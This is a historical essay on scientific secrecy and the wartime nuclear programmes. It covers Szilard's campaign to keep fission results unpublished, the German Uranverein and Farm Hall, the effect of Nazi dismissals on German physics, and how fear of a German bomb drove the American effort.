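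The Columbia physicists had meanwhile found the same thing. They finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. The next day they sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would accept the majority's view, and he asked the journal to delay publication.

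Then they heard about the French note. Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which was the number that mattered. He also argued that silence would put pressure on the French, since the Americans could read French results but the French could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, who took some time to decide.

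On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee, cabled a friend on Joliot-Curie's team with a more practical plan. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, which would record the date to protect the physicists' claim to priority but would not print the papers until it was safe. Two leading British physicists and a group in Washington that had been working on neutrons from fission offered their support, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Bohr, who was visiting America, went along with the plan although he doubted that it would work. By this point the campaign had involved or approached nearly twenty people, none of them in Germany or the Soviet Union.

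The French refused in early April. Joliot-Curie's last cable read "QUESTION STUDIED MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW". Weart gives several reasons:

- Joliot-Curie believed in open science and disliked secrecy on principle.
- The French expected someone else to publish if they didn't, and they needed the credit to raise money for research on nuclear power.
- The proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr would have been more convincing.
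- They thought that a bomb was many years away, and that manuscripts passing between four countries would leak anyway.
- An American news agency had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made their discovery, so the secret seemed to be out.

Most of these reasons concern what the French expected others to do. Fermi's silence in February may have hurt the chances of an agreement as much as anything Joliot-Curie believed.

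On 7 April the French sent *Nature* their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which the journal published on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5. The French estimate was more alarming than the Columbia group's estimate of about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible, and it convinced many physicists that one could happen. In Britain Thomson decided to warn his government, while in Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. The French estimate may also have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union.

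Weart thinks the campaign came "within an inch of success". Success would have meant a delay of months, since other physicists could have measured the number for themselves, but even that might have been valuable. When war broke out that September, scientists in France, Britain and Germany all stopped publishing on fission. Szilard had needed physicists to stay silent for about five months, after which governments and patriotism would have kept them from publishing without his campaign.

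### The censorship of 1940

The United States was not yet at war, and American physicists kept publishing. Roosevelt's uranium committee did nothing to stop them, and as late as April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard withheld a paper in which he argued that a reactor would probably work, and he persuaded Herbert Anderson to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Because withholding work hurts young physicists more than famous ones, Szilard also proposed a fund to compensate people for papers they did not publish.

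That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret, Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side this time and Fermi complied. In late May Louis Turner agreed to delay his paper on what became plutonium. Two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, did not know their work was sensitive, and in June they published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

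Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then made secrecy routine. He chaired a small committee of the National Research Council and wrote on his own initiative to the editors of scientific journals, who agreed to send him any paper related to fission. His committee released the harmless papers and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers, with a promise to publish them later under their original dates. Within weeks, journals had stopped publishing sensitive American work on fission.

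Several things had changed since 1939. The plan now needed the consent of only one country's physicists, and it went through a few editors, so nobody had to trust every laboratory. Authors could still get credit for discovering something first. France was also collapsing, which made the danger hard to deny. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

This collective restraint was an achievement, but its purpose was to avoid helping an enemy. It is much easier to ask physicists for that than for a promise not to build a weapon the enemy might be building.

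### Did the graphite secret matter?

The carbon measurement offers the best test of what secrecy achieved, because the Germans did later reject graphite, the form of carbon that the Americans used in their reactors. In early 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured how far slow neutrons spread through graphite before it absorbed them. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), he found a diffusion length of about 35 cm, while the correct value was about 50 cm. The diffusion length $L$ depends on how freely neutrons move through the material, $D$, and how strongly the material absorbs them, $\Sigma_a$:

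$$L = \sqrt{\frac{D}{\Sigma_a}}$$

If $D$ is the same in both cases, the shorter length means $(50/35)^2 \approx 2$ times as much absorption. This was enough to make graphite look useless as a moderator, so the Germans turned to heavy water, which they had to get from Norway and never had enough of.

Weart argues that if Fermi had published his much lower figure, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". On this view, German physicists would have noticed the mistake and built a graphite reactor, which could have made plutonium.

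Heisenberg encouraged the idea that one bad measurement was to blame. In a 1967 interview he said that Bothe had left air between his graphite blocks, and that the nitrogen in it had absorbed neutrons. Others blame impurities, especially boron, which absorbs a great many neutrons even in trace amounts. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) argues instead that Bothe was right to find the graphite available in Germany too impure to use.

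*Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, a summary of the same research by EPJ, the journal that published it, reports that Fermi's own tests in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's. It attributes the later American success with graphite to the discovery that year, in Pennsylvania, of an unusually boron-free petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite. If so, the measurement that Fermi kept secret in 1940 had not settled, even for him, whether graphite would work.

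Publishing Fermi's result might still have helped the Germans. A physicist who saw that Fermi's graphite absorbed far fewer neutrons than his own would have had good reason to suspect impurities. But he would have needed a cleaner raw material and a manufacturer to process it. So secrecy probably kept a useful clue from Germany, but it's much less clear that it prevented a German reactor.

### What secrecy cost

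Secrecy also kept the carbon result from friendly scientists. After France fell, members of the Paris team fled to England, where their preference for heavy water shaped British reactor work. The British still considered carbon an unlikely choice, though Anderson and Fermi's result might have changed their minds.

The silence was also informative. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Moscow did not depend on his guess, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project. But he had learned that a secret existed without learning any of the physics, and that could be enough for a government deciding whether to start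 a programme.

Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. But they may have made little difference in the end, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI warns that nobody separately checked her conclusions. One of them, that Joliot-Curie's paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, goes further than Weart's evidence. Weart connects the paper to official research on nuclear energy in Britain and Germany and only "perhaps" in the Soviet Union.

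### How many people can keep a pact?

A simple calculation shows why Heisenberg's number matters. Suppose that each of $n$ people keeps an agreement with probability $p$, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep it is

$$P = p^n$$

If each person independently has a 95% chance of keeping the pact, all twelve members of a small group keep it with probability $0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$, and all members of a group of a hundred with probability $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. Each of the hundred would have to be about 99.4% reliable to match the small group's chance. The 95% is invented, but at any plausible figure a large pact is less likely to hold than a small one if everyone is equally reliable.

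But people don't decide independently. If all twelve always acted alike, the pact would hold with probability 0.95, and so would a pact of a hundred. If no two of the twelve ever broke it on the same occasion, their 5% risks would add up and the probability would fall to $1 - 12 \times 0.05 = 0.40$. So if each person is 95% reliable, the probability that a pact of twelve holds could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.95.

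A scientist's reliability is also not a fixed trait. Fermi held back his papers when his colleagues wanted to, and lost interest in doing so once the French had published. The French published partly because they expected others to. People are less likely to keep a pact they expect to fail, and a proposal from the right person can make everyone more reliable at once.

The calculation also assumes that one breach would end the pact. That is about right for secrecy, since every physicist in the world could learn from a single article in *Nature* how many neutrons to expect from each fission. It is too pessimistic for an agreement not to build a bomb, because a physicist who broke the pact would still have needed a government, uranium and many colleagues.

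But the larger problem for any such pact lies with the people outside it. Suppose all twelve keep their word, while fifty outsiders each have a 5% chance of making the same discovery within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$. These numbers are invented too, but Weart's list of the discoveries behind the bomb, with a few additions from other historians, shows how often outsiders did succeed:

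| Discovery | Who made it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction | One team in Paris, two at Columbia | March–April 1939 |
| A reactor would work with a suitable moderator | Szilard; the Paris team; Heisenberg; several Soviet groups | June 1939 – February 1940 |
| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Anderson and Fermi | Spring 1940 |
| A reactor could make a new bomb material | Turner; von Weizsäcker; Bretscher and Feather; Houtermans | 1940–41 |
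| A bomb needs only a small mass of pure uranium-235 | Frisch and Peierls | Early 1940 |

Within about nine months of each other, physicists in at least four countries worked out that a reactor was possible, and none of them had published it. An agreement not to publish could not have prevented this, because they were all reasoning from the same physics. The carbon result was easier to keep secret than the uranium-235 calculation, because it depended on a delicate measurement and very pure material, while the calculation only required someone to think of doing it.

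A pact not to build the bomb would have faced the same difficulty of knowing whom to include. In the summer of 1939 the obvious people to invite were Fermi, Bohr, Joliot-Curie, Heisenberg and perhaps Szilard. A list of twelve drawn up that summer could easily have left out Frisch and Peierls, whose calculation changed British policy the following year. Frisch had only just arrived in Birmingham, and Peierls saw no connection between his formula and a weapon.

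## Did the loss of scientists cost Germany the bomb?

Frisch and Peierls were in Birmingham because of Hitler. Frisch lost his post in Hamburg in 1933, and Peierls, a Berliner on a fellowship abroad that year, decided not to go back. In Britain they used their calculation to persuade officials that a bomb was feasible. Had they been able to stay in Germany, they might have persuaded German officials instead. Whether that would have led to a German bomb depends on what else the country lacked.

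### Who left

The Nazis passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service on 7 April 1933, little more than two months after taking power. Most German professors were civil servants, and further decrees covered university staff who were not. Universities had to remove anyone with even one Jewish grandparent, as well as Communists and others whom the regime considered politically unreliable. The law at first exempted people who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Many of them left anyway, including the Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber, and the government withdrew the exemptions in 1935.

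In *Peer Effects in Science* (2009), the economist Fabian Waldinger counted the losses using university calendars and archival lists of dismissals. He found that German universities dismissed 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians in 1933 and 1934. Jews made up about 0.7% of the German population. More physicists left later in the decade. The historian Ute Deichmann told the Minnesota Daily that the data suggest 16 to 25% of physicists emigrated.

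These percentages understate the loss, because the people dismissed were often the best in their fields. Einstein and Hans Bethe both left Germany, and Bethe later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

Germany also lost foreigners who had made their careers there. Szilard, Teller, von Neumann and Eugene Wigner all came from Budapest. Hungary had restricted the number of Jewish university students since 1920, and all four had studied or worked in Germany before moving to Britain or the United States. Wigner later led the design of the Hanford reactors. Italy lost Fermi, whose wife was Jewish, after it passed racial laws in 1938. He took his family to Stockholm that December to collect his Nobel Prize and sailed on to New York. His former colleague Emilio Segrè was visiting California when he lost his chair in Palermo under the same laws. At Los Alamos, Segrè's group discovered why plutonium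 would start reacting too early in a gun-type bomb.

Meitner stayed longer than most. According to the Jewish Review of Books' *The Nuclear Option*, her job was safe at first because private industry, not the state, paid for her institute. Her Austrian citizenship also protected her until Germany annexed Austria in 1938. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2022) found that dismissed Jewish academics were more likely to emigrate if they had more ties to people who had left in 1933 and 1934.

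### What the dismissals did to German science

Waldinger studied whether scientists do better work when they have good colleagues. This is usually hard to tell, because good scientists tend to gather in the same departments. The dismissals offered a way around this problem because they removed people for reasons unrelated to the work of those who stayed, and some departments lost several people while others lost none. Waldinger followed all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at Germany's 33 universities from 1925 to 1938, and compared the publications and citations of those who lost colleagues with those of the rest.

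He found no sign that scientists became less productive when their departments lost people. But a physicist who lost a co-author of average quality became about 13% less productive, though only if the two had published together in the previous four years.

Waldinger (2016) compared the dismissals with wartime bombing in *Bombs, brains, and science*. Losing 10% of the scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), and the effect lasted. Losing 10% of the buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and it later recovered.

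These results are only indirect evidence about the bomb, because journal articles are a poor measure of the ability to build weapons. But they suggest that the dismissals did damage mainly by removing gifted people, and much less by making the remaining scientists worse at their work.

### Who remained

The German authorities responded quickly to the discovery of fission. The Reich Research Council set up a rather ineffective uranium club in spring 1939, and in September the Army Ordnance office replaced it with a group of its own. Kant (2002) estimates in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* that not many more than 70 to 100 scientists took part over the whole war.

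Army Ordnance also took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. Its Dutch director, the Nobel laureate Peter Debye, left for the United States rather than become a German citizen. The army wanted the institute to be the centre of the programme, but most of the academics had little respect for Kurt Diebner, the army physicist who now ran it. In practice the work remained divided among nine groups. Kant gives rough headcounts for 1940–42:

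| Leader | Place | Main work | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bothe | Heidelberg | Nuclear measurements | 6 |
| Klaus Clusius | Munich | Isotope separation, heavy water | 4 |
| Diebner | Gottow, near Berlin | Nuclear measurements | 6 |
| Hahn | Berlin | Fission products, new heavy elements, isotope separation | 6 |
| Paul Harteck | Hamburg | Heavy water, isotope separation | 5 |
| Heisenberg | Leipzig and Berlin | Reactors, isotope separation | 7 |
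| Hans Kopfermann | Kiel, later Göttingen | Isotope separation | 2 |
| Nikolaus Riehl | Oranienburg, near Berlin | Uranium production | 3 |
| Georg Stetter | Vienna | Nuclear measurements, new heavy elements | 6 |

The Uranverein was small, with about 45 people, but not mediocre. In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), the historian Mark Walker considers Hahn, Heisenberg, Bothe, Harteck and Clusius scientists of the first rank.

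Hahn's group mostly studied the chemistry of fission. He disliked the Nazis and had misgivings about the project. Kant says Hahn comforted himself with the naive belief that his chemistry had no immediate connection with a weapon. Hahn also hoped to keep young scientists away from the front.

Heisenberg worked out the theory of the reactor. In December 1939 he reported that natural uranium and a moderator could produce energy, but that enriching uranium-235 was the only way to make an explosive many times more powerful than any existing one. He apparently thought he had solved the basic problems by 1940, and he left most of the detailed work to others. In 1943 and 1944 he was publishing on elementary particles. Kant contrasts this with the Manhattan Project scientists, who worked on their weapon full time.

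### A good layout, ignored

In the spring of 1942, German reactor research was still about level with American research. That May, Heisenberg's Leipzig group measured more neutrons leaving an arrangement of uranium and heavy water than a neutron source was supplying. According to Kant, Fermi's team got its first such result a month later.

The Germans then fell behind, partly because of how they arranged the uranium. Heisenberg's experiments used layers of uranium and moderator, which are relatively easy to analyse mathematically. Diebner proposed a lattice of uranium cubes hanging in heavy water. A neutron can leave a small cube in any direction and slow down in the moderator, whereas one that travels along a uranium layer stays among uranium-238 nuclei that may absorb it. Fermi and Szilard had chosen a lattice early in their work.

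Diebner and Karl-Heinz Höcker, a young theorist, wanted to move on to lattices, but Heisenberg insisted on finishing his layer experiments. Walker thinks this may have held the programme back. Heisenberg's group did not use a lattice until its last experiment, at Haigerloch in early 1945, which came very close to a self-sustaining reaction.

Diebner, who was in Germany, had the right idea, so the loss of people like Fermi and Szilard does not by itself explain this delay. Heisenberg had a low opinion of Diebner's abilities, and the programme had so few people of Heisenberg's standing that hardly anyone could overrule him.

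Shortages mattered too. In spring 1940 Harteck tested uranium oxide with dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) as the moderator, but he could not get enough uranium oxide to show any multiplication of neutrons. Kant thinks that with enough material the idea would quite likely have produced a chain reaction before Fermi's. This seems optimistic, since Fermi's reactor needed about 50 tons of uranium and uranium oxide. Kurt Starke, a chemist in Hahn's institute, found neptunium independently of the Americans, but the Germans had no neutron source strong enough to produce detectable plutonium. Starke looked for it in 1943–44 with Joliot-Curie's cyclotron in occupied Paris but did not find it.

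### Who decided against a bomb?

At the end of 1941 the army had to decide whether to turn its research project into an industrial one. A 150-page report, probably by Diebner and younger scientists, strongly recommended doing so, although it described a bomb as a distant prospect. Army Ordnance refused. Germany had failed to defeat Britain, the Soviet army was counter-attacking, and the project would have competed for scarce materials with weapons that were needed at once.

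The scientists kept looking for support, and on 26 February 1942 they gave a series of popular lectures to a restricted audience in Berlin. Erich Schumann, the army's head of research, opened with a talk called "Nuclear Physics as a Weapon", and Hahn and Heisenberg spoke after him. Kant says the lectures convinced the army's leaders that no bomb would be ready during the war. The army gave up control of the project, but the scientists got money for further research.

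On 4 June Heisenberg and his colleagues met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* says Germany abandoned the idea because Heisenberg expressed scepticism at this meeting. It also wrongly calls him the head of the project. Walker argues that Army Ordnance had made the decision on its own more than half a year earlier, and that Heisenberg misrepresented this after the war by crediting a meeting in which he had played a large part. Kant dates the army's withdrawal slightly later, to around the February lectures. On either dating, the army had already declined to start an industrial-scale bomb programme before Heisenberg advised Speer, so his advice did not stop one.

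### What the microphones recorded

In the summer of 1945 the British interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. Nine of them, including Hahn, Heisenberg, Diebner, Harteck and von Weizsäcker, had worked on uranium; the tenth, Max von Laue, had not. The transcripts are valuable but incomplete. According to Physics Today, the British kept only the passages they thought important, mostly in English translation, and reused the recording discs.

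On 6 August the officer in charge told Hahn about Hiroshima. Hahn felt personally responsible for the deaths and needed several drinks before he could go down to dinner and tell the others. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When he heard it had not, he said the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that "some dilettante in America" had made it up. The longer report on the nine o'clock news convinced him that it was real.

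In *Bomb Apologetics*, Bernstein and Cassidy examine what Heisenberg said about the critical mass. Before the news, he doubted that the Americans could have ten tons of pure uranium-235, and told Hahn that 30 kg of it would not explode. Hahn asked why he had once said that 50 kg was enough. Later that evening, Heisenberg admitted that he had never worked it out, because he had never believed that anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. He then did a calculation for Hahn.

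Heisenberg started from the 80 rounds of doubling that a bomb needs. He assumed that a neutron travels about 6 cm before it splits a nucleus, and that the next neutron sets off in a random direction. After 80 such steps, the chain will typically have moved $\sqrt{80}$, or about nine, steps from where it started. He took this distance as the radius of the uranium:

$$R \approx 6\ \text{cm} \times \sqrt{80} \approx 54\ \text{cm}$$

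Heisenberg told Hahn that this meant about a ton of uranium-235, but it actually meant about 13 tons, more than any bomber of the time could carry.

The more serious mistake was to assume that the lump had to contain the whole of a wandering chain. The reaction can continue even if many neutrons escape, so the critical radius is only about the length of a single step. For Heisenberg's 6 cm, that gives about 17 kg. (Bernstein and Cassidy say 1 kg, which seems to be a slip.)

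Eight days later, Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a lecture in which he presented a much better theory and a critical radius of 6.2 cm, which corresponds to a mass of about 19 kg. Walker says in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that this estimate was still inaccurate, but good enough to show that a bomb would fit in an aircraft.

After the news, the scientists discussed what Germany could have done. In the American Institute of Physics' *Farm Hall Transcripts*, Heisenberg said that in spring 1942 the physicists would not have had "the moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men, which is close to the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. Von Weizsäcker thought the real reason they failed was that the physicists, "on principle", had not wanted to succeed. Hahn replied that he didn't believe this, but was thankful that they had failed. Diebner blamed officials who wanted immediate results.

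Horst Korsching, who had worked on isotope separation, said that cooperation on the American scale would have been impossible in Germany because each scientist dismissed the others' work as unimportant. Walther Gerlach, the programme's last administrator, shouted at Korsching not to contradict him. Karl Wirtz, one of Heisenberg's colleagues, said the Germans had put one man on a method of isotope separation that the Americans might have put ten thousand on.

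### Error, conscience or cost

Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the American mission that captured the German scientists, blamed their failure on scientific mistakes. In *Alsos* (1947) he claimed that they had imagined a bomb as a reactor running out of control, and had not known that plutonium could be used as an explosive. Walker rejects both claims. Von Weizsäcker had pointed out in 1940 that a reactor could produce a new explosive, and Heisenberg had distinguished an explosive from a reactor in his first report. Walker traces part of the confusion to a second-hand report that Hahn's institute put the mass of a bomb at eight tons, which was probably the mass of a reactor. Goudsmit later admitted that he had been wrong on some details.

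In a more careful account, Bernstein and Cassidy accept that the Germans knew about fast fission in uranium-235 and about plutonium, but find that the Germans had solved none of the hard problems of bomb design. They think Heisenberg never calculated the critical mass properly before August 1945.

Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, reply that he could easily have done so. His 1939 report already had a formula for a uranium sphere with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons. Suppose a source supplies $n$ neutrons a second and $n'$ escape from the uranium. If $R$ is the radius of the sphere and $\ell$ is a length that depends on the material, then

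$$\frac{n'}{n} = \frac{1}{\cos(R/\ell)}$$

For a tiny sphere the ratio is close to 1, since the uranium adds hardly any neutrons. It rises as the sphere grows and becomes infinite at the critical radius, $R = \pi\ell/2$, where the reaction no longer needs a neutron source. Heisenberg only had to put in a value of $\ell$ for nearly pure uranium-235.

Meyer and Schwarz suggest that Heisenberg used the random walk on 6 August as a simple picture for Hahn, who was a chemist. This doesn't explain why he gave Hahn the wrong critical mass or said he had never worked it out. But they show that he knew the mathematics he needed. Most likely, he could have found the critical mass in 1940 but didn't try. British and American physicists had shown just as little interest in the problem until Frisch and Peierls took it up.

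Von Weizsäcker's claim about principle reached the public through Jungk's book, which presented the German physicists as having conspired to keep the bomb from Hitler. There is some evidence of reluctance. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that he had been glad "at the bottom of my heart" to be working on a reactor rather than a bomb, and Hahn's relief seems genuine. But Erich Bagge, another of the ten, thought it absurd for von Weizsäcker to speak for all of them. Gerlach wept, and the British compared him to a defeated general. Von Weizsäcker himself had sent his idea for a new explosive to the army. Jungk later admitted his book was "wishful thinking".

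Von Laue gave conflicting accounts. In 1959 he wrote that the prisoners had developed their version of events in conversation after Hiroshima, and that he had heard no ethical argument. But in August 1945 he had told his son that basically none of them wanted to put such a weapon in Hitler's hands. He may have been repeating what the others were saying.

Walker's explanation is that both officials and scientists judged that a bomb would take too long. Until 1942 the Germans expected to win soon and wanted weapons they could use at once. After that, they saw that a bomb would not be ready before the war ended, and conditions kept getting worse. He adds that the scientists had no reason to sabotage a bomb they thought could not be built in time.

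This explanation fits the documents best, and according to Physics Today, historians generally thought the Farm Hall transcripts confirmed it. Scientific error could still have played a part, since any estimate of how long a bomb would take depends on how much uranium-235 it needs. But the army's 150-page report was probably the anonymous one that put the critical mass between 10 and 100 kg. If so, Heisenberg's bad calculation at Farm Hall cannot explain the army's decision, because the army either had a roughly correct figure when it turned down a bomb or saw no reason to change its mind when it received one.

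### Five programmes compared

Germany was one of five countries with a wartime bomb programme, and refugees contributed much to only two of the five. The German headcount in this table comes from Kant, and most of the rest comes from Ord.

| Programme | Scientists | Industry | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 6,000–10,000 (informal estimate) | Full-scale uranium-235 and plutonium plants | Weak until late 1941, then very strong |
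| British | Small university teams, including refugees | No full-scale plants; joined the American project | Moderate from 1940 |
| German | 70–100 over the war | Some uranium and heavy water; no bomb material | Moderate from 1939; army refused to expand |
| Soviet | About 20 in 1943, with 30 support staff | Small; short of uranium | Low priority after the 1941 invasion; moderate from 1943 |
| Japanese | About 100 | Small; short of uranium | Moderate from 1941 |

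Keeping its physicists was not enough to get a country the bomb. Japan had not expelled its physicists and had about as many researchers as Germany, but it did not get a bomb either. Britain had the best theory in the world in 1941 and still needed American industry. No programme produced a bomb without an enormous industrial effort, and only the United States made such an effort during the war. Five cases are too few to separate the causes cleanly, because the American programme was ahead in scientists, money and safety from attack at the same time.

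Germany had the resources for big weapons projects. At Farm Hall, von Weizsäcker asked how many people had worked on the V-1 and V-2, the flying bomb and rocket that Germany fired at London, and Diebner said thousands. The regime could have put far more people on uranium than it did, though von Weizsäcker pointed out that Allied bombers would have destroyed the factories.

Germany would hardly have had time to build a bomb even at the American pace. The United States tested its first bomb 34 months after Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project. If Germany had started a full programme at the Speer meeting in June 1942 and moved at the same pace, it would have tested a bomb in April 1945, when the Allies were already capturing its physicists. Starting a year earlier would have left more time, but in mid-1941 even the United States had not decided on a full programme.

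### How much the lost scientists explain

The number of scientists who left explains very little of Germany's failure to build the bomb. If the universities had not dismissed 13.6% of the profession, the Uranverein might have been proportionally larger, with about 80–115 scientists instead of 70–100, but still tiny next to the Manhattan Project.

The quality of the scientists Germany lost may have mattered more than their number. People like Fermi, Bethe and Peierls could have corrected Heisenberg about the reactor layout and calculated the critical mass years earlier. Some might also have argued for a bomb with more conviction. In the United States, Szilard and Oliphant pestered officials until they acted, and nobody of Heisenberg's standing did the same in Germany. But the refugees did this out of fear of Hitler. Germany would have needed a different government to keep them, and that government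 might not have gone to war.

The scientists' emigration probably does more to explain why the United States had a bomb by 1945 than why Germany did not. Refugees made the calculation that started the British programme, which then spurred the American one, and they solved some of the hardest problems at Los Alamos. Better physicists in Germany could have produced a working reactor sooner and made a stronger case for a bomb, but they would still have needed the factories that the army had refused to build.

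## Did fear of the other side's scientists start the race?

Many of the refugee physicists had studied or worked with the Germans who stayed behind and thought highly of them, but had almost no idea what they were now doing. Outsiders can't see a secret programme's laboratories or results, so they tend to judge it by what they knew before the secrecy began, which is mostly who its scientists are. But a scientist's fame is poor evidence of what he is working on. Heisenberg was publishing on elementary particles in 1943, and he would have been just as famous if he had spent that year designing a bomb.

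### What Einstein told Roosevelt about Germany

Einstein's letter of August 1939, which Szilard, Wigner and Teller persuaded him to send, shows how little information the refugees had. The Nuclear Museum's *Einstein-Szilard Letter* gives the full text, most of which is about uranium. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction now seemed almost certain in the near future, and that a single bomb of the new type, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, though such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, look for uranium ore and raise money for university experiments, from private donors if necessary.

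Only the last paragraph of Einstein's letter deals with Germany. He wrote that he understood the Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines they had seized. He suggested this might be because von Weizsäcker, whose father was a high official in the German government, worked at an institute in Berlin where physicists were repeating American experiments.

The evidence for a German programme in Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was a halt in exports and a physicist's family connections. The guess was right, since the German war office had started its secret project that spring. But the letter gave Roosevelt no way to tell how many people Germany had working on uranium.

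The letter also achieved less than its fame suggests. It led to the uranium committee, but Grace concludes in MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. The programme accelerated only after the MAUD report. Fear of the other side's scientists seems not to have been enough to start a race until people believed the weapon could be built.

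In June 1942, as fear of a German bomb grew, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory where Fermi was building his reactor, urged Vannevar Bush to speed up the work. "If the Germans know what we know", he wrote, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German progress. He estimated the date by assuming that German physicists were as capable as his own and had started earlier. The argument also favoured more support for his laboratory, though he seems to have believed it.

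### Heisenberg's reputation

Much of the fear centred on Heisenberg. Victor Weisskopf, who had helped Szilard with his secrecy campaign, was one of many émigrés who feared from the start of the war that Heisenberg would build a bomb. A contributor to The New York Review of Books writes that this fear "reached almost incredible intensity", and that intelligence reports seemed to confirm it. The Nuclear Museum gives Heisenberg's presence in Germany as a reason the Manhattan Project's leaders kept worrying after the Germans had given up on a bomb.

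Late in 1944 American intelligence sent an agent, Moe Berg, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a gun and had to judge largely by his own impression whether Heisenberg was close to a bomb. He decided that Heisenberg was not. The mission is an unusually clear case of a government judging a whole programme by one scientist.

Information about what scientists were doing could also calm the fear. In an interview published by AIP, a physicist who spent the war in England, apparently Peierls, recalled checking the lecture lists that a German physics journal printed every semester. The lists were hard to fake, because local people would have noticed if a professor wasn't giving his advertised lectures. Almost all the German physicists were in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. A list from Britain or the United States would have looked very different, because so many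 physicists there had left for war work. Heisenberg was not lecturing, which was probably worrying, but a bomb project on the American scale would have taken many more physicists away from teaching.

### Why silence did not reassure Groves

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. The British had better networks in Europe than the Americans did, including an informant at a German scientific publisher. They could follow Heisenberg's movements easily, and they saw no sign of industrial construction.

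General Groves did not accept this as final. In January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But he noted that the evidence was indirect, and that the reports that Germany had enough raw material first had to be explained.

Whether Groves was right depends on how well Germany could have hidden a bomb project. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability $p$ that the project exists, and that an existing project would escape notice with probability $h$. If the analyst sees no sign of one, the probability becomes

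$$p' = \frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)}$$

If $p = 0.5$ and a project has an 80% chance of escaping notice, seeing nothing lowers the probability that the project exists only to 44%. If it has a 10% chance of escaping notice, the probability falls to 9%. These numbers are invented, but the value of $h$ did change during the war. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls thought a separation plant need not be big enough to attract attention, so seeing nothing would have meant little. By 1944 Groves had built Oak Ridge and knew how enormous such a plant was. Unless the Germans had found a much easier method, Allied aircraft and spies should have seen something.

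Some American leaders did change their minds. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that the country had been in a serious race "in the early part of this effort".

Proof that Germany was not close to a bomb came from Alsos, the mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe to investigate German atomic research. In Paris its officers questioned Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory the Germans had used. He believed they had made little progress. According to the Nuclear Museum, the most useful thing he provided may have been a list of the German scientists who had visited him, including Diebner and Bothe. A few clues then led Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, to the university in Strasbourg, where the Nazis had installed several leading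 scientists. According to HistoryNet, the captured scientists refused to talk but left behind a large collection of papers. In November 1944 Goudsmit concluded from these papers that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves was not certain until the Allies had captured the German laboratories and physicists the next spring.

Fear of a German bomb had justified the Manhattan Project, but the work continued after Germany was no longer a threat. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos because that threat had ended.

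### Was the race a mistake?

Haydn Belfield, who works on existential risk, argued in 2022 that the wartime race rested on a mistake. Germany decided in 1942 not to build a bomb, so the United States had no competitor for the next three years. He thinks the scientists' advocacy mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world earlier, perhaps by a decade. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American economic output in its peak year, and he doubts that Congress would have spent so much in peacetime. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

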